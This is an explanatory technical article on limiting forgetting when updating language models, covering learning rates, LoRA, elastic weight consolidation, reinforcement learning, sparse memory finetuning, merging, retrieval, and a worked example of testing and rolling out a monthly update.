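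A lower learning rate usually reduces forgetting, but the model needs more training to learn the same amount. In small models, *Forgetting in Language Models* found that the number of steps needed rose in inverse proportion to the rate, so a tenth of the rate took about ten times as many steps. Lowering the rate below a certain point brought no further benefit. With replay, the researchers could use a high rate and finish sooner without much forgetting.

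More training steps don't always make up for a low learning rate. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning to a tenth of its usual value. The models forgot less but did worse on the new task, even with ten passes through the data instead of two.

The best learning rate also depends on which abilities the developer wants to keep. Öncel and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B at nine rates between 0.000001 and 0.0003. Scores on questions about news events, from both before and after the model's knowledge cutoff, were highest near 0.00003 and collapsed at 0.0003. The average score on general benchmarks, however, was still rising at 0.0003. A developer who chose the rate with the best benchmark average would therefore have picked the one at which news scores collapsed.

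The old facts were as easy to damage as the new ones, so the conflict is not simply that new facts need large steps and old skills need small ones. Öncel and colleagues suggest that a specific fact depends on precise weights, while a general skill is spread more widely across the weights and is harder to disrupt. They ran the full comparison on only one model, so other developers would need to test both abilities at several learning rates.

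### Low-rank updates

Instead of changing every weight, developers can use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α scales the update. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 128, B and A together have about 1 million, or 6% as many.

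Evidence is mixed on LoRA, a method often recommended to prevent forgetting. In one test in *Forgetting in Language Models*, a 205-million-parameter model trained on mathematics with LoRA learned less and forgot more than one trained in full. Öncel and colleagues found little difference between full training and LoRA at rank 128 and above. On questions about events after its training cutoff, Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.484 before the update, 0.540 after full training, and 0.525 and 0.534 with LoRA at ranks 128 and 256. On older questions, all four versions scored between 0.530 and 0.537.

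LoRA took about as long as full training but needed less memory. Its most dependable advantage is that it leaves the original weights unchanged, so a developer can undo the whole update by removing the added matrices.

### Protecting important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, lets every weight change but makes it costly to change those that matter for old tasks. It adds a penalty to the loss:

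L(w) = L_new(w) + (λ/2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i before the update, λ is the strength of the penalty, and Fᵢ is the weight's importance. Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information, which measures how much the model's predictions on old data would change if the weight changed slightly. In the two-weight network, F is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second, so training would settle at (1, −1), the solution that satisfies both tasks.

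The method needs old data only once, to calculate the importances, but the developer has to store two extra numbers for every weight. It also treats each weight separately, although two weights may matter only in combination. And because it measures importance at the old weights, its estimates become less reliable as the weights change. It can still add to the protection that other methods provide. Watts and colleagues found that it balanced learning and forgetting better in models pretrained with SAM than in ordinarily pretrained models.

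### Letting the model practise

Training on the model's own fresh answers is another way to limit the damage. It often costs little in performance on the new task, but following instructions was an exception in the experiments by Chen and colleagues:

| Model | Training | Gain on new task (points) | Drop on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised, on a larger model's answers | 25.2 | 27.8 |
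| Llama 3.1 8B | Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Supervised, on a larger model's answers | 24.2 | 5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 17.0 | 0.2 |

Reinforcement learning avoided most of the drop, but its gain was about 7 points smaller. It also takes more computing, because the model has to generate new answers throughout training, and the developer needs a reliable way to score them. Generating answers only once per pass takes less computing and kept most of the protection.

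Reinforcement learning often includes its own KL penalty, but removing it made little difference in most of these experiments. That penalty covers only the model's answers to new-task prompts, while the one in *Forgetting in Language Models* covers text like the old training data. This may be why only the second penalty had a large effect.

Practice suits skills that the model can already manage some of the time, but it is little use for teaching last month's news.

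### Changing only a few memory slots

For new facts, a developer can confine the update to a small part of the network. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of 1 million slots, from which the model reads only a few for each token. Training every slot that a new text uses still caused severe forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. They therefore gave each slot the score

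score = (slot's share of lookups in the new batch) × log[(|B| + 1)/(b + 1)]

where |B| is the number of batches of ordinary text in a comparison set and b is how many of those batches used the slot. They used 1,000 such batches. A slot that appears in all of them scores log(1) = 0, so training leaves it alone. For a slot that appears in only nine, the share is multiplied by about 4.6. Training then changes only the highest-scoring slots, 500 at a time in the main experiment.

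The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, and tested it on Natural Questions, a general-knowledge benchmark. Its score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse updates. The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the other two.

This test was unusually hard for the other methods because each batch contained only paraphrases of a single fact, with no replay. The 89% drop therefore does not predict the effect of an ordinary update on mixed text. The sparse method also used a different optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), but it still forgot less when all three methods used the same one.

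The main obstacle to sparse memory finetuning is that most existing models have no memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to pretrained models. It reports that the modified models learned quickly and forgot little, while full fine-tuning taught the models little and severely reduced their performance on math word problems.

### Undoing a bad update

If an update has damaged a model, only rolling back to a saved copy of the earlier weights restores the old model exactly. A copy takes little storage, about 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes per weight. The main drawback is that the model also loses everything useful it learned in the update.

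Retraining the damaged model is less certain to work. If the model still has the old skill but no longer uses it, a short run on examples of that skill may be enough. More training on generally good text may not restore it, as the failed attempts to repair the junk-trained Llama show. It is usually safer to return to the saved version and repeat the update with better data, a lower learning rate or more replay. This requires another training run and a record of the data used in the first one.

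Model merging tries to keep the benefits of both versions by averaging their weights:

merged weights = α × old weights + (1 − α) × new weights

Merging a model's weights with those of the model it came from takes almost no computing and no training data, but Harmon and colleagues found it unreliable. They tested it on three 7-billion-parameter models. Adding even a small share of the old weights made the code specialist perform worse, and OpenThinker3 got much worse. Only the first OpenThinker model improved overall, and the gain was slight. It still got some questions wrong that the unmerged version had answered correctly.

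Harmon and colleagues suspect that the old and new weights were too far apart. A network halfway between two good networks isn't necessarily good, and the risk probably grows with the distance between them. The researchers also note that earlier successes often merged eight or more models instead of two. Thede and colleagues found that merging let their models learn more of the new material than their replay method did, but also made them forget much more.

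### Leaving the weights alone

A developer can avoid all of this damage by putting the new material in a searchable store and adding relevant passages to the model's context when a user asks a question. An outdated document can be corrected in minutes, without retraining the model. This method works best for facts that change often, such as prices, rules and product details.

Retrieval still has limits. Every retrieved passage makes the context longer, and a wrong passage can mislead the model. Retrieval also doesn't keep a model fully up to date. Öncel and colleagues cite work by Dai and colleagues in which models got worse at questions about recent news even when they could look up articles. Retrieval is also a poor substitute for training when the model has to learn a language or a skill that won't fit into a few passages. Many developers could use retrieval for facts that change and update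 the weights only for broader abilities, which would also leave fewer updates to check.

### A monthly update, step by step

Suppose a company runs a model that answers engineers' questions about industrial machines. Every month, the company trains the model further on new manuals and repair reports, with 1% replay.

Before the first update, the company collects a fixed test set of 20,000 questions with verified answers and keeps them out of all training data. It uses half to judge each candidate version and saves the other half for a final check, because a damaged version might pass the first half by luck after enough attempts. Each month, it also uses a smaller set of new questions to check whether the update has taught the model anything.

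Both versions are tested on the same hardware and software. Kübler and colleagues found that moving an unchanged model to different hardware shifted its score on one benchmark by 0.53 points, which could hide a real loss or be mistaken for one.

**A loss threshold.** The company decides that it can tolerate a loss of up to 1 point. It will release a candidate only if

measured drop + 1.645 × standard error < 1 point

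In past updates, about 10% of answers changed between right and wrong, so with 10,000 questions the standard error of the measured change in accuracy is √(0.1/10,000), or about 0.32 percentage points. An update passes if its measured drop is no more than 0.48 points. An update that truly lowers accuracy by 1 point therefore has a 5% chance of passing, while one that leaves accuracy unchanged has about a 94% chance.

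With 1,000 questions, the standard error would be 1 point, so a candidate would have to score at least 0.65 points better than the old version to pass the same threshold. A harmless update would fail about three times out of four. The company needs about 6,200 questions to give a harmless update an 80% chance of passing. A looser limit could let real damage through instead. For example, a 2-point limit would have missed the 0.79-point loss that Kübler and colleagues detected in a compressed model.

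A model can also get worse at one skill while its average score barely changes. The company divides its 10,000 questions into 20 groups of 500 and looks for an unusually large drop in any of them. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm near 5%, it sets the risk for each group at 0.25%. With so few questions per group, it can flag only drops of about 4 points or more. It therefore writes extra questions for the most important skill, which is warning engineers about dangerous repairs.

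In a control run, the company trains a second copy of the old version the same way, but on an equal amount of data from an earlier month that caused no trouble. This doubles the cost of training but helps find the cause of a failure.

This month's first candidate gets 830 answers newly wrong and 610 newly right, a drop of 2.2 points, so it fails. The control, trained by the same method on older data, drops by 1.9 points, so the new manuals and reports can't be the main problem. If the control had kept its score, the company would have searched the new data for errors or unfamiliar material.

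The company halves the learning rate, raises replay from 1% to 5%, and starts again from the old version. The second candidate gets 560 questions wrong that the old version got right, and 520 right that the old version got wrong. Accuracy drops by 0.4 points with a standard error of 0.33, so the upper limit on the drop is 0.94 points and the candidate passes. It also passes on the questions saved for the final check.

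In a **staged release**, the company gives the new version to a random 1% of its users, then to 10%, then to everyone. Users still on the old version serve as a comparison, because both groups ask similar questions in the same week. Suppose engineers normally mark 80% of answers as useful. After 20,000 ratings of the new version and many more of the old, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 percentage points, so a fall of 1 point would be detectable. The true error is somewhat larger, because each engineer rates many answers. A staged release can also expose problems that the frozen tests missed, such as a server fault or a new kind of question.

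Engineers keep the earlier version ready on the company's servers until the new release is complete, so they can switch back in minutes. They save its standing instructions, software settings and stored memory along with its weights, since restoring the weights alone might not restore the old behaviour. They also decide in advance how large a fall in ratings will trigger a rollback, so they don't have to debate it during a failure.

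The company compares each candidate with the first version as well as last month's. A loss of 0.4 points passes the monthly test, but twelve such losses would add up to 4.8 points in a year. If the total loss exceeds 2 points, the company goes back to the first version and trains it on all the data accepted since then, mixed with replay data.
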